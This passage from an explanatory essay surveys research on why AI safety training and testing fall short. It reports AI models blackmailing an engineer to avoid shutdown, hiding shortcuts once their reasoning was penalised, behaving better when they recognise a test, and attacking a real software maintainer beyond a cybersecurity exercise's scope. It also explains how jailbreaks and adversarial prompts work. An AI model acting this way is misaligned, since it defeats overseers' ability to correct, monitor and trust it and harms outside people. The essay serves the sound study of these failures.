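Safety training can also teach a rule that is too narrow or too rigid. In *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks*, Choi and Kwon (2026) tested whether models could give up a normally safe choice once it had become harmful. In one scenario, an AI agent notices a process writing heavily to a company's file server. A routine backup would look much the same, so the cautious choice is to log the event and wait for a person. Waiting becomes dangerous when an update shows that the process is encrypting thousands of files.

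The main test used 351 multiple-choice dilemmas from an existing safety benchmark, with an update of this kind added to each. On dilemmas that a model had answered correctly without the update, the 12 models kept their original choice, which was now harmful, in 32.4% of cases on average. On commonsense questions with comparable updates, they kept the original answer only 15.1% of the time. Every model kept its original answer more often on the safety questions, though the gap was under one percentage point for Qwen3-32B and almost 56 points for Llama-3.1-8B.

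Misunderstanding was not the main reason the models stuck with the old choice. In a separate check, three models correctly predicted the harmful result in 271 of 320 cases where they had stuck with it. About three quarters of 121 written explanations from 11 models ruled out a type of action whatever the circumstances. Choi and Kwon compare this to goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a goal that matched the intended one during training but diverges from it later.

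Some of the rigidity may be sensible, because people seeking harmful help often invent a justification, and a model should be wary of unverified claims. Across seven models, the average rate of sticking with the old choice rose from 25.0% in the standard test to 44.4% when the prompt described the update as unverified. In a smaller set of 24 scenarios where the update came from a sensor or monitoring system, models rarely stuck with the old choice. The dilemmas put the AI in charge of a decision, so they do not directly measure misuse. The equivalent failure in misuse would be to keep answering innocent-looking questions after the conversation has revealed what the answers are for.

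*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's efforts to correct a failure in its Claude 4 models. In fictional scenarios, these models sometimes took seriously unethical actions to achieve a goal or avoid replacement, such as blackmailing an engineer to prevent a shutdown. Their safety training had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat, but in the scenarios they were agents that could use tools and act on their own.

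The researchers think this gap in training was largely responsible, and that the models fell back on what they had learned about AIs in pretraining, partly from science fiction. As evidence, they found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when a scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

They first tried training on scenarios like the test. About 10,000 examples of an assistant declining to misbehave reduced the misbehaviour rate only from 22% to 15%. Examples in which the assistant also reasoned about its ethics and values reduced it to about 3%, and a larger set of these reduced it to about 1%. Yet training on scenarios like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained this way, almost never used blackmail in the test, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. Kutasov and colleagues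 warn that such training can make misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much overall.

Training worked better with a less obvious dataset of conversations in which a user asks for advice about an ethical dilemma they face, and the assistant replies thoughtfully and in line with Anthropic's constitution. The assistant never faces the temptation itself. Three million tokens of these conversations improved the test result as much as 85 million tokens of scenarios resembling the test, and the resulting model also did best on an older version of Anthropic's broad alignment audit. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. When the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution more closely, the misbehaviour rate was 19%. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs cut the blackmail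 rate from 65% to 19%.

The researchers think training on the advice conversations worked because it taught ethical reasoning as well as correct answers. Underdetermination suggests a related explanation. Scenarios resembling the test fit both the rule "behave ethically" and the rule "decline the bait in stories like this one". The second rule doesn't help the model advise somebody else, so the advice conversations are more likely to teach the first.

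These methods have not fully solved the problem. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports four more kinds of failure in frontier models from several developers, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

### Lessons that hit the wrong target

A reward or penalty can train the wrong behaviour even when it works exactly as written. Developers read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. In a small Google training run that was not part of any production model, a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to this reasoning too. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

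During training, terms related to cheating became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of cheating in its solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty could no longer depend on the reasoning, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop in mentions.

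The model could have reduced the penalty either by not taking shortcuts or by not writing about them, and it moved towards the second. If the signs in the solutions are a fair guide to how many shortcuts it took, the number it didn't mention roughly quadrupled.

Anthropic disclosed a similar mistake, in which a technical error exposed about 8% of a Mythos model's reasoning traces to the reward. The error also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and nobody noticed it for a long time. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a critical online post, argues that such errors make written reasoning less trustworthy as evidence of what a model intends.

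Mistaken targets have also affected widely used products. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. In May, the company said it had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone. One was an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which show whether users liked an answer but not whether it was good for them. OpenAI believed the changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check, and acknowledged that user ratings can favour agreeable answers.

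Grok's "MechaHitler" episode, in July 2025, is weaker evidence about training because it began with a change of instructions. xAI apologised and blamed a software update, separate from the language model, that was live for 16 hours. The update restored old instructions for Grok to be blunt, not to fear offending people, and to match the tone of the post it was answering on the social network X, so Grok echoed extremist posts.

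This explanation and Elon Musk's complaint that the underlying model was to blame may both be partly right, though they seem to conflict. The instructions specified a certain tone, and what Grok said in that tone depended on its training. The instructions were also ambiguous in the same way as training examples, since whoever wrote them presumably did not want Grok to match the tone of a neo-Nazi.

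### How often training works as intended

Post-training mostly generalises in the intended direction. A model trained on a limited set of conversations can help with subjects that none of them covered, and refuse many harmful requests that no developer wrote down. The cases above overrepresent failures and surprises, because researchers publish surprising results and users complain about failures. In Zershaaneh Qureshi's summary of a podcast interview, Owain Evans, who worked on the fish-recipe experiments, calls today's broadly helpful chatbots a success for existing methods. He also suggests that narrow training on good behaviour may lead to broader good behaviour, the positive counterpart of emergent misalignment.

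Some experiments support this optimism. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents devise training methods against ten measurable failures, such as deception and sycophancy. The best methods significantly reduced the failures they targeted, and the gains carried over to a benchmark the agents had not used, to behavioural audits and to larger models. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of their constitutional documents lasted through later reinforcement learning, and that alignment kept improving during it.

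The optimists are largely right about ordinary use, but the same evidence is less reassuring about misusers, who look for the exceptions. Kutasov and colleagues think training directly against a specific jailbreak is sensible, but a developer can do that only for jailbreaks it already knows about. Evans thinks models entrusted with higher-stakes decisions will need to be far more reliable, and he points to subtle failures in current ones. In one of his examples, Claude gave a lower probability that the AI investment bubble would burst if the user mentioned possibly investing in Anthropic, but not if the user mentioned Google or OpenAI.

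Developers have also become better at improving behaviour than at predicting the result. Kutasov and colleagues were surprised by how little the obvious training data helped and how much the advice conversations did. They don't fully understand why several of their methods work, and write that these gaps "limit our ability to fully predict how the techniques will behave" in new settings. They found their best dataset by testing many versions, so they can only be as confident in it as they are in the tests.

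## Why tests do not show what a model will do in use

Suppose a developer tries 10,000 requests on a model and sees no failures. This limits how often the model can be failing. If it fails on a fraction p of all requests, and the developer draws n of them independently, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest failure rate still reasonably compatible with a clean result is the one that makes this chance 5%:

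(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

If a model passes n tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 10,000 such tests the bound is 0.03%, so a service that handles 100 million requests could still produce 30,000 failures. The true number may be far smaller, or zero, but the tests can't show that. To lower the bound to one failure in 100 million requests, the developer would need 300 million tests without a failure.

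The bound also holds only if graders notice every failure and the test requests resemble those the model will get in use. If graders catch only half of the failures, the bound doubles to 6/n.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) illustrates both assumptions. It describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the real internet. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the incidents. The fourth, from January 2026, was found only in August, in transcripts that the search had missed. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

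Four incidents in 481 million, or less than one in 100 million, is a misleadingly low failure rate. A model can break into outside systems only if it can reach them, and the first stage of the scan flagged only 9.2 million transcripts for possible signs of internet access. All four incidents also came from misconfigured evaluations built by a single outside partner, and the rate on those evaluations must have been far higher.

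Earlier testing had given only partial warning. Anthropic had described milder forms of the same behaviour in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models, but considers these incidents more serious. It has since raised its risk rating for misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", citing the uncertainty that such disclosures created.

### Forecasting failures before they happen

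Counting failures discards information about how likely each request is to cause one. A request that the model refused in testing might produce a harmful answer one time in a thousand or one time in a billion, and the rule of three treats both cases alike. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured each request's chance of producing the unwanted behaviour, which they call its elicitation probability, and used these probabilities to forecast failures that had not yet occurred.

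Their method has five steps.

1. Take a sample of requests and estimate the elicitation probability p of each. Researchers can do this by sampling many answers or, more cheaply, by reading off the probability that the model assigns to one particular harmful answer.
2. Convert each p into a score, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. Keep the ten highest scores.
4. Fit a straight line relating those scores to the logarithm of their rarity. The highest score among 1,000 requests, for example, counts as a one-in-1,000 score.
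5. Extend the line to the number of requests expected in use.

The straight line comes from extreme-value theory, the statistics of extremes such as record floods and heatwaves. The largest values drawn from many different distributions tend towards one of three patterns, whatever the rest of the distribution looks like. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel pattern, one of the three, under which the relationship in step 4 becomes a straight line at the extreme end.

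To see the effect of the double logarithm, suppose the one-in-100 request has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ and the one-in-1,000 request has 10⁻⁴. Going from 100 requests to 1,000 shrinks the size of the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4. If the trend follows a straight line, each further tenfold increase in requests shrinks it by another third, to about 2.7 at 10,000 requests and 1.8 at 100,000. The worst request in the sample of 1,000 worked only once in 10,000 tries, but the forecast is that 100,000 requests will include one that works about once in 60.

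For the main experiment, a model wrote 100,000 requests for each of 19 pieces of dangerous chemical or biological information. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 of these requests as the test sample to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They did this for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models of both.

The forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but some misses were very large, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50). A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 250). Its forecasts were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extreme-value method. Low forecasts are the dangerous ones because they make a model look safer than it is. When the researchers used 900 requests to forecast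 the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten.

The total risk can be high even when no single request reliably produces a harmful answer. If each of 100,000 requests has a 1 in 50,000 chance of producing one, the chance of at least one harmful answer is about 86%.

Overall, the forecasts remained useful for up to about a thousand times as many requests as the sample contained. But a popular service receives billions of requests a day, so a forecast from 1,000 requests would have to cover at least a million times as many. Jones and colleagues think the forecasts could hold at that scale, but checking this would have been too expensive.

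The method's line depends on just ten requests, so another sample may give a different forecast. A small sample may also not include requests extreme enough for the line to be straight. Most of the tests tracked the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, although a model could give the same information in many other words. In a smaller test with sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the method correctly predicted when the worst request would succeed in more than half of attempts 75% of the time.

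The main limitation is that the researchers drew the sample and the later requests from the same source. They acknowledge that real attackers may adapt their requests to the model, but did not test this. Other researchers are trying to estimate rare outputs from a model's internals, which would reduce the need for sampling but still require an assumption about which requests the model will receive.

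### Right once and right every time

Most published test scores give the share of questions a model answers correctly on one try. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter standard. The Google researchers wrote 136 simple problems, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam, and made four versions of each. They ran 18 models six times on all 544 questions, then estimated how often a model would answer all four versions of a problem correctly four times each, or sixteen correct answers in a row.

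The top five models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on one try. On the stricter standard they averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. If each answer had an independent 97% chance of being right, sixteen in a row would all be right only 61% of the time. The models did better because their errors cluster on particular questions. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six runs, and the rest from questions it got wrong only sometimes.

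Failing one version of a problem was only a weak sign that a model would fail the others. When one of the 12 best models made mistakes on a problem, they were usually all on one version. In one spatial problem, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, giving 78 wrong answers in 108 runs. The other three versions together produced only 11 wrong answers. Someone who had tested only one of those three would have concluded that the models could do the task.

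These failure rates are not typical, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had already answered incorrectly, and 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception. The results also don't show that people are more consistent than models, since nobody gave people the same question repeatedly. People answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, fewer than the best models did.

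The difference between the two standards still matters for safeguards, because someone trying to misuse a model may need it to fail only once. Single-try scores can make two models look closer in reliability than they are. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 6.6 points below GPT-6.2 Astra on one try but 29.4 points below it on the stricter measure. About 4.4 points of the 29.4-point gap came from refusals of harmless questions.

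### Models that recognise a test

Test results are also a poor guide if a model can recognise tests, an ability known as evaluation awareness, and behaves differently in them. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the situations it takes to be real and never in those it recognises as tests. If it recognises nine tests in ten, testers will measure a rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the rate in real use. More tests of the same kind would make the testers more confident in this figure without correcting it.

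Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned the possibility of a test significantly more often than earlier models. For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, the company also looked for awareness of being tested that the model did not put into words. In an automated audit described in the system card, an investigator reviewed each transcript using tools for reading the model's internal state, and a judge then scored the evidence of awareness from 1 to 10.

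A score of 6 or more means that internal evidence links the model's awareness of being tested to a specific choice it made. Mythos 5.2 reached this level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5 (cheema, 2026). *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the online post that reports these figures, criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The criticism seems fair, because without such an estimate a reader can't tell how far to adjust the audit's other results. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should behave consistently whether or not it thinks it is being tested, but the audit scores suggest that it often doesn't.

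*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small outside experiment on how a model's behaviour changes when it is told it is being tested. The experiment gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with an easy way to cheat. Adding one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut the cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The same line barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stronger misuse safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

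Fable 5.2 also rarely cheated on most of peralice's other bait tasks. But it cheated on an ordinary programming task that happened to have exploitable flaws, and it seemed to lie and overclaim about as much as Opus 5.5. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the findings hold up, tests built around obvious bait will make this model look more honest than it is.

### What a model says it should do

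An easier way to test a model is to ask it whether an action would be acceptable. Research by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, suggests the answer can be a poor guide to what the model will do.

The research followed a July 2026 incident, which UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) summarises. During a cybersecurity exercise, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an unrelated, real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 acted outside the exercise's scope in nine of 43 runs. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without its usual cyber safeguards.

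Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reconstructed the episode in a simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. AI agents on long tasks periodically replace their working history with a summary. To the summary that Mythos 5 would have had just before the attack, the researchers added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise. Then they either let the model continue the task or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

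With about four additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16 additions, it still kept attacking in every run when left to continue. It attacked in 3 of 25 runs even when the researchers added a section telling it not to.

Six of the seven models in the comparison, including two from OpenAI, often attacked in situations where they had said an attack would cause real harm. The size of this gap between what the models said and did depended on the question, and the gap was clear in only three models when the researchers asked just whether the maintainer was real. The models had considered possible harm to real people in 11% to 57% of the runs where they attacked, depending on the model. Mythos 5 often dismissed this concern with poor arguments. For example, it treated a file of instructions for AI coding assistants as a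 sign that the maintainer was an AI, though many human programmers keep such files.

Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that alignment training may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions, though they did not test this. This would fit the gap Kutasov and colleagues found between ordinary chat and work as an agent. The Mythos 5 experiment is a reason not to assume that a model which calls a harmful act wrong in conversation will refuse to take part in it during a long task. It does not measure misuse, because nobody had asked the model to attack an outsider.

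Mythos 5 justified attacking its targets on the grounds that they were simulated, whereas newer models seem to behave better when they suspect that their alignment is being tested. Opus 5.5 did not attack, and Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because it suspected such a test more often. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree over whether newer models improved through better training or through awareness of being tested. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of this comparison because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the results.

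### Predicting what a model will be able to do

Developers decide which safeguards a model needs partly by testing whether it can do dangerous things. They can forecast one measure of its overall ability quite well. During pretraining, a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, falls smoothly as developers use more computing power:

loss ≈ A × compute^(−α)

A and α are constants that developers estimate from smaller training runs. If α is 0.05, ten times as much computing reduces the loss by about 11%. Jones and colleagues chose the Gumbel pattern partly by analogy with this law.

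A model's loss is an average over all kinds of text, so a particular skill, such as finding flaws in software, may barely affect it. Performance on tasks with many steps can also jump suddenly. Suppose a task has 20 steps and all of them must go right. A model that completes each step 80% of the time will finish the task about 1% of the time. That rises to 12% at 90% per step, 36% at 95%, and 82% at 99%. Steady improvement on the steps can therefore look like a sudden new ability. A developer who measured the steps separately might predict the jump, but would have to know in advance which steps mattered.

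Particular abilities can follow trends, but those trends can change. In one set of hacking tasks, UK AISI found that the length of task leading models could complete on their own was doubling every few months. The doubling then sped up, putting recent models above the earlier trend.

Tests can also be too easy to show the limits of a model's ability. Before Mythos 5 was released, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. Mythos 5 solved some that no public model had solved in METR's tests, and METR could not use the tasks to set an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR judged, partly from additional evidence provided by Anthropic, that the results were consistent with steady progress.

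A model's score also depends on how much computing power the tester lets it use during the test. AISI found that raising the usual limits changed the measured ability of AI agents, the difficulty of the tasks they could solve and the apparent pace of progress in the field. The effect varies by task. In Kelly and colleagues' exam, giving Gemini 4 Carbon more time to reason raised its strict score from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following problems, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision problems.

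A well-funded misuser may spend more on a task than the testers did, and so get more out of the model than the tests suggested was possible. But AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so some of the measured successes may overstate a model's skill.

### Whether any amount of testing could be enough

The difficulties described so far are practical. Marcus Arvan, a philosopher at the University of Tampa, thinks there is also a difficulty in principle. He makes this argument in *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, a Scientific American opinion article based on his own academic paper.

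1. A language model can face an effectively unlimited number of situations.
2. Researchers can observe only a tiny fraction of them, whether they study its answers or its internal workings.
3. Infinitely many rules, some aligned with human values and some not, fit any such set of observations.
4. So no set of observations can establish that the model has learned an aligned rule.

Arvan compares two rules a model could follow: tell humans the truth, or tell them the truth until it gains power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026, and then lie. Before that date, no test could distinguish the two rules. The date has passed, but the same argument works with any later date. Refusal training has a less extreme form of this underdetermination.

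One reply is that the argument would rule out all learning from experience. The philosopher Nelson Goodman made the point in the 1950s with an invented colour, "grue". A thing is grue if it is first examined before some future date and is green, or if it is not examined before then and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, yet nobody expects emeralds first examined after that date to be blue. If knowledge required excluding every rival rule, nobody could know that a bridge will still stand tomorrow.

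Arvan's argument also applies to his own remedy. He concludes that models can be adequately aligned only as people are, through policing, military force and social practices that reward good behaviour and deter bad. But the evidence that deterrence works is finite too, so it also fits the rule "deterrence works until tomorrow".

The reply succeeds against the claim that tests tell us nothing. A large number of rival rules does not make any of them likely. Bayes' theorem gives the effect of test results on the odds between two rules:

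odds after testing = odds before testing × (probability of the results under rule 1 / probability of the results under rule 2)

Arvan's two rules predict the same test results, so the fraction is 1 and testing leaves the odds unchanged. If there was no reason before the tests to think that training had produced a rule containing that date, there is still none afterwards.

So the tests gave no evidence against the second rule. To be confident that a model has not learned it, developers need something else, such as an understanding of how training works or of the mechanism inside the model. Physics provides that kind of understanding for bridges. Developers understand language models much less well, although Arvan is too quick to dismiss research on their internals. Researchers can observe only some of a model's answers, but they can have access to all of its weights, and a sufficiently good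 account of how those weights work could cover inputs that nobody has tried.

Rules that change under some condition are also more plausible in language models than in emeralds, as Dubiński and colleagues' fish-recipe experiment showed. Evaluation awareness is more troubling, because it can make a model behave differently in tests than in use, which is the difference that tests need to rule out. Arvan mentions it too, and says that if models were misaligned, we would probably find out only after they had caused harm. This claim about likelihood needs evidence from real models, because counting possible rules cannot support it. The evidence is mixed, as only some misbehaviour has shown up in tests first.

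Arvan writes about what models themselves might do, but the part of his argument that holds up applies at least as strongly to misuse. Unlike a scientist's next observation, which nobody chooses in order to prove the scientist wrong, a misuser's next request may be chosen because it could make the model behave differently than it did in tests.

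## Why a determined user can find what testing missed

An average failure rate describes what happens when people send a model ordinary requests. Someone trying to misuse the model cares more about the request it handles worst. If p(x) is the probability that request x produces a harmful answer, and f(x) is the share of ordinary requests that are x, then

average risk = sum over all x of f(x) × p(x)

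worst-case risk = the largest p(x) for any x

A request that always produces a harmful answer makes the worst-case risk 100%, but it adds nothing to the average risk if ordinary users never send it.

Someone trying to misuse the model still has to find that request, and feedback makes the search much faster. Suppose a request has 17 features that a user can vary, each with two settings, and only one of the 131,072 combinations gets past the model. Trying them in random order takes about 65,500 attempts on average. If the user could tell after each change whether it had helped, about 17 attempts would be enough. Real models give much less feedback than this, but a partial answer is still a clue. Once someone has found a jailbreak, other people can reuse it. *Why AI safety controls are not very effective* (2026), a New York Times report carried by The Star, describes people sharing some jailbreaks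 online and hoarding others so that companies won't fix them.

Researchers often say that a defence has to work for all inputs, while an attacker needs only one that fails. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) counters that the field has paid too little attention to what real attackers can do, and that reviewers have rejected defences because of attacks nobody had specified. This objection also applies to misuse, where the worst request that somebody with limited time and skill will find matters more than the worst one that exists.

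### Adversarial examples in images

Researchers have studied this problem longest in image recognition. Science News' *AI chatbots can be tricked into misbehaving. Can scientists stop it?* recounts how computer scientists found in 2013 that they could alter a photo so slightly that it looked unchanged to a person but made a program misidentify it. The program might classify a school bus as an ostrich with high confidence. In 2018, another team caused a similar error by putting stickers on a stop sign. Researchers call such inputs adversarial examples.

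A simplified calculation shows why tiny changes can have such a large effect. Suppose a program scores a small colour picture by adding up its 3,072 colour values, each multiplied by either +1 or −1. Shifting every value up or down at random by 3% of its range typically changes the score by about 1.7. Shifting every value by the same amount, but always in the direction that raises the score, changes it by about 92. Random noise would therefore be a poor test of this program. Real networks are more complicated, but an attacker who has a copy of the network can calculate which way to shift each value in much the same way.

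The most successful defence is adversarial training, in which developers attack the model during training and teach it the right answer to the altered inputs. It aims to minimise

average over training examples of (largest error that any allowed change can cause)

*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) measured how well adversarial training worked on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten categories. The best programs identified nearly 100% of unaltered pictures. When an attacker could change each colour value by up to 3%, the best published result was 71%, which the team raised to 74%. This was real progress, since an undefended program gets almost none of the altered pictures right, but each step of adversarial training took about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

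The team predicted that accuracy under attack would level off near 90% however much computing power developers used. Reaching that level with current methods would take 25,000 advanced chips about 3,000 years. People also scored about 90% in a small test because some of the altered pictures no longer matched their labels, so part of the gap between 90% and perfect accuracy comes from the test itself.

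*AutoAdvExBench* (2025) counts more than thirty published image defences that researchers found ineffective against adaptive attacks, which are designed for the particular defence. Nicholas Carlini, who broke many of the defences, summed up the field in 2024: "we wrote over 9,000 papers in ten years and got nowhere". Adversarial training has held up against adaptive attacks, according to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), but it scales poorly to large models, does not carry over to other kinds of attack and lowers accuracy on normal pictures. Some other defences come with a mathematical guarantee, but it usually covers only very small changes to an image, and larger changes can still be too small for a person to notice.

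Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* that language models may be harder to defend than image models. Researchers working on image models had a clear definition of a successful attack and a limit on how much an attacker could change. For language models, no formula defines a harmful answer, and a jailbreak can be any text. However, an attacker cannot change a word gradually as they can a pixel, which helps defenders by making automated search less efficient. When the paper was written, human experts still found stronger jailbreaks than algorithms did.

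Rando and colleagues accept that newer models may fail less often on average, but say that worst-case security has "barely improved". They point out that a user can split a harmful request into questions that each look harmless. This is their reply to the view that jailbreaks should be easier to stop than image attacks because a model should never explain how to build a bomb, whatever the context. In response to the view that several imperfect safeguards together may be enough, they agree that such systems have clear benefits, but warn that complexity and secrecy make them harder to test rigorously. The paper dates from early 2025, so its assessment does not cover today's best-defended systems.

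### Two proposed causes

*Jailbroken*, by Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), gives the best-known explanation of why jailbreaks work. It proposes two causes, competing objectives and mismatched generalisation. (The Wei whose team studied the weights of Llama-2 is a different researcher.)

Competing objectives arise because developers train a model to follow instructions and be helpful as well as to refuse harmful requests. A prompt can bring these aims into conflict, so that the model can refuse only by disobeying an instruction that looks harmless. In the earlier reward example, a refusal scored 10 points more than a harmful answer, which kept the probability of harm to about 0.005%. If a prompt lowers the refusal's helpfulness score by 7 points, the gap shrinks to 3 and the probability rises to about 5%. Perfect training would not prevent this, because the conflict is in the reward.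 The developer could give safety more weight, but the model would then probably refuse more harmless requests.

Mismatched generalisation arises because pretraining covers many more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model may understand a request in a form it never learned to refuse. For example, The Star reports that researchers in Italy weakened the safeguards of 31 AI systems by using verse. Developers can add more forms to the safety training, but a more capable model also understands more forms. Wei and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 Turbo resisted some disguised requests only because it couldn't read them, whereas GPT-4 could read them and sometimes complied.

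The researchers tried 28 kinds of jailbreak on 32 harmful requests adapted from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own safety tests. When they asked plainly, GPT-4 gave the harmful answer to 3% of the requests and Claude v1.3 to none. On both models, every request could be jailbroken by at least one kind, though no single kind worked on every request. On 317 new requests, at least one of the three strongest kinds worked on 96% of requests to GPT-4 and 99% of requests to Claude. To test the first cause, the researchers changed two kinds of jailbreak so that they no longer created a conflict. Their success rates on GPT-4 fell from 22% to 6% and from 25% to zero.

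These models are long out of date, but *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still calls the explanation a prominent hypothesis. It also notes that researchers still don't understand well why safeguards fail against particular jailbreaks. Wei and colleagues could confirm the explanation only indirectly, because they had no access to the inner workings or training data of commercial models.

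More recent evidence fits the second cause. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) tested five families of jailbreak on seven open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Disguised requests had the highest overall success rate and worked at least some of the time on every model. Larger models were not reliably harder to jailbreak, although the ranking of models depended on how the researchers measured success.

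### A theorem about prompts

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, give a mathematical argument that making harmful behaviour rare may do little to protect against a well-chosen prompt. They describe the text a model produces as a mixture:

model = α × harmful component + (1 − α) × well-behaved component

Here α is the weight of the harmful component before the model reads any prompt. The better the safety training, the smaller α is. Each sentence also has a behaviour score between −1 (very bad) and +1 (very good). The theorem has two conditions:

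- **The harmful component stays harmful.** Its average score is at most γ, a number below zero, whatever the prompt.
- **The two components stay distinguishable.** However much text the harmful component has already produced, its next sentence is typically much more probable under the harmful component than under the well-behaved one. More exactly, the average of log(probability under the harmful component / probability under the well-behaved one) is always greater than β.

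If both hold, then for any positive number ε there is a prompt that pushes the whole model's average score below γ + ε. The length of this prompt, in sentences, is at most about

(1/β) × (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

where the logarithms are natural ones. The proof uses Bayes' theorem. A prompt changes the odds that the model will continue from the harmful component:

odds after the prompt = α / (1 − α) × (prompt's probability under the harmful component / its probability under the well-behaved one)

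If the prompt is text drawn from the harmful component, each sentence adds more than β to the logarithm of the odds on average. At least one such text must do at least as well as the average, so the prompt described in the theorem exists. It takes about log(1/α)/β sentences to bring the odds to even, and the other two terms account for the sentences needed to get from there to near certainty. The log 4 is slightly larger than necessary, since the same proof works with log 2, but the difference is only 0.7/β sentences.

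For ε = 0.1, the formula gives these lengths:

| Weight of the harmful component (α) | Sentences if β = 5 | Sentences if β = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| One in a million (10⁻⁶) | 3.5 | 0.9 |
| One in a trillion (10⁻¹²) | 6.3 | 1.6 |
| One in a quintillion (10⁻¹⁸) | 9.0 | 2.3 |

Each row cuts α a millionfold, which adds log(1,000,000)/β, or about 14/β, sentences to the prompt. That is 2.8 sentences if β is 5 and 0.7 if β is 20, the two ends of the range that Wolf and colleagues estimated for Llama models. Generating n answers and showing the user only the best-behaved one also helps little, because it adds only log(n)/β sentences. If β is 5, choosing the best of 1,000 answers adds less than one and a half sentences.

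### Whether the theorem applies to real models

Any probability distribution can be split into two parts, so calling a model a mixture assumes nothing by itself. The two conditions are much stronger. Under them, harmful text in a prompt makes harmful behaviour more likely, because it counts as evidence for the harmful component. Refusal training aims for the opposite, a model that responds to harmful text by refusing. If a model always did this, it would have no component that stays harmful regardless of the prompt, and the theorem would not apply.

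The theorem therefore applies only to models with a persistently harmful component. Any such model has a jailbreak, however small that component is. The reward formula doesn't show whether real models have such a component, because a harmful answer's probability could be above zero but still tiny after every prompt.

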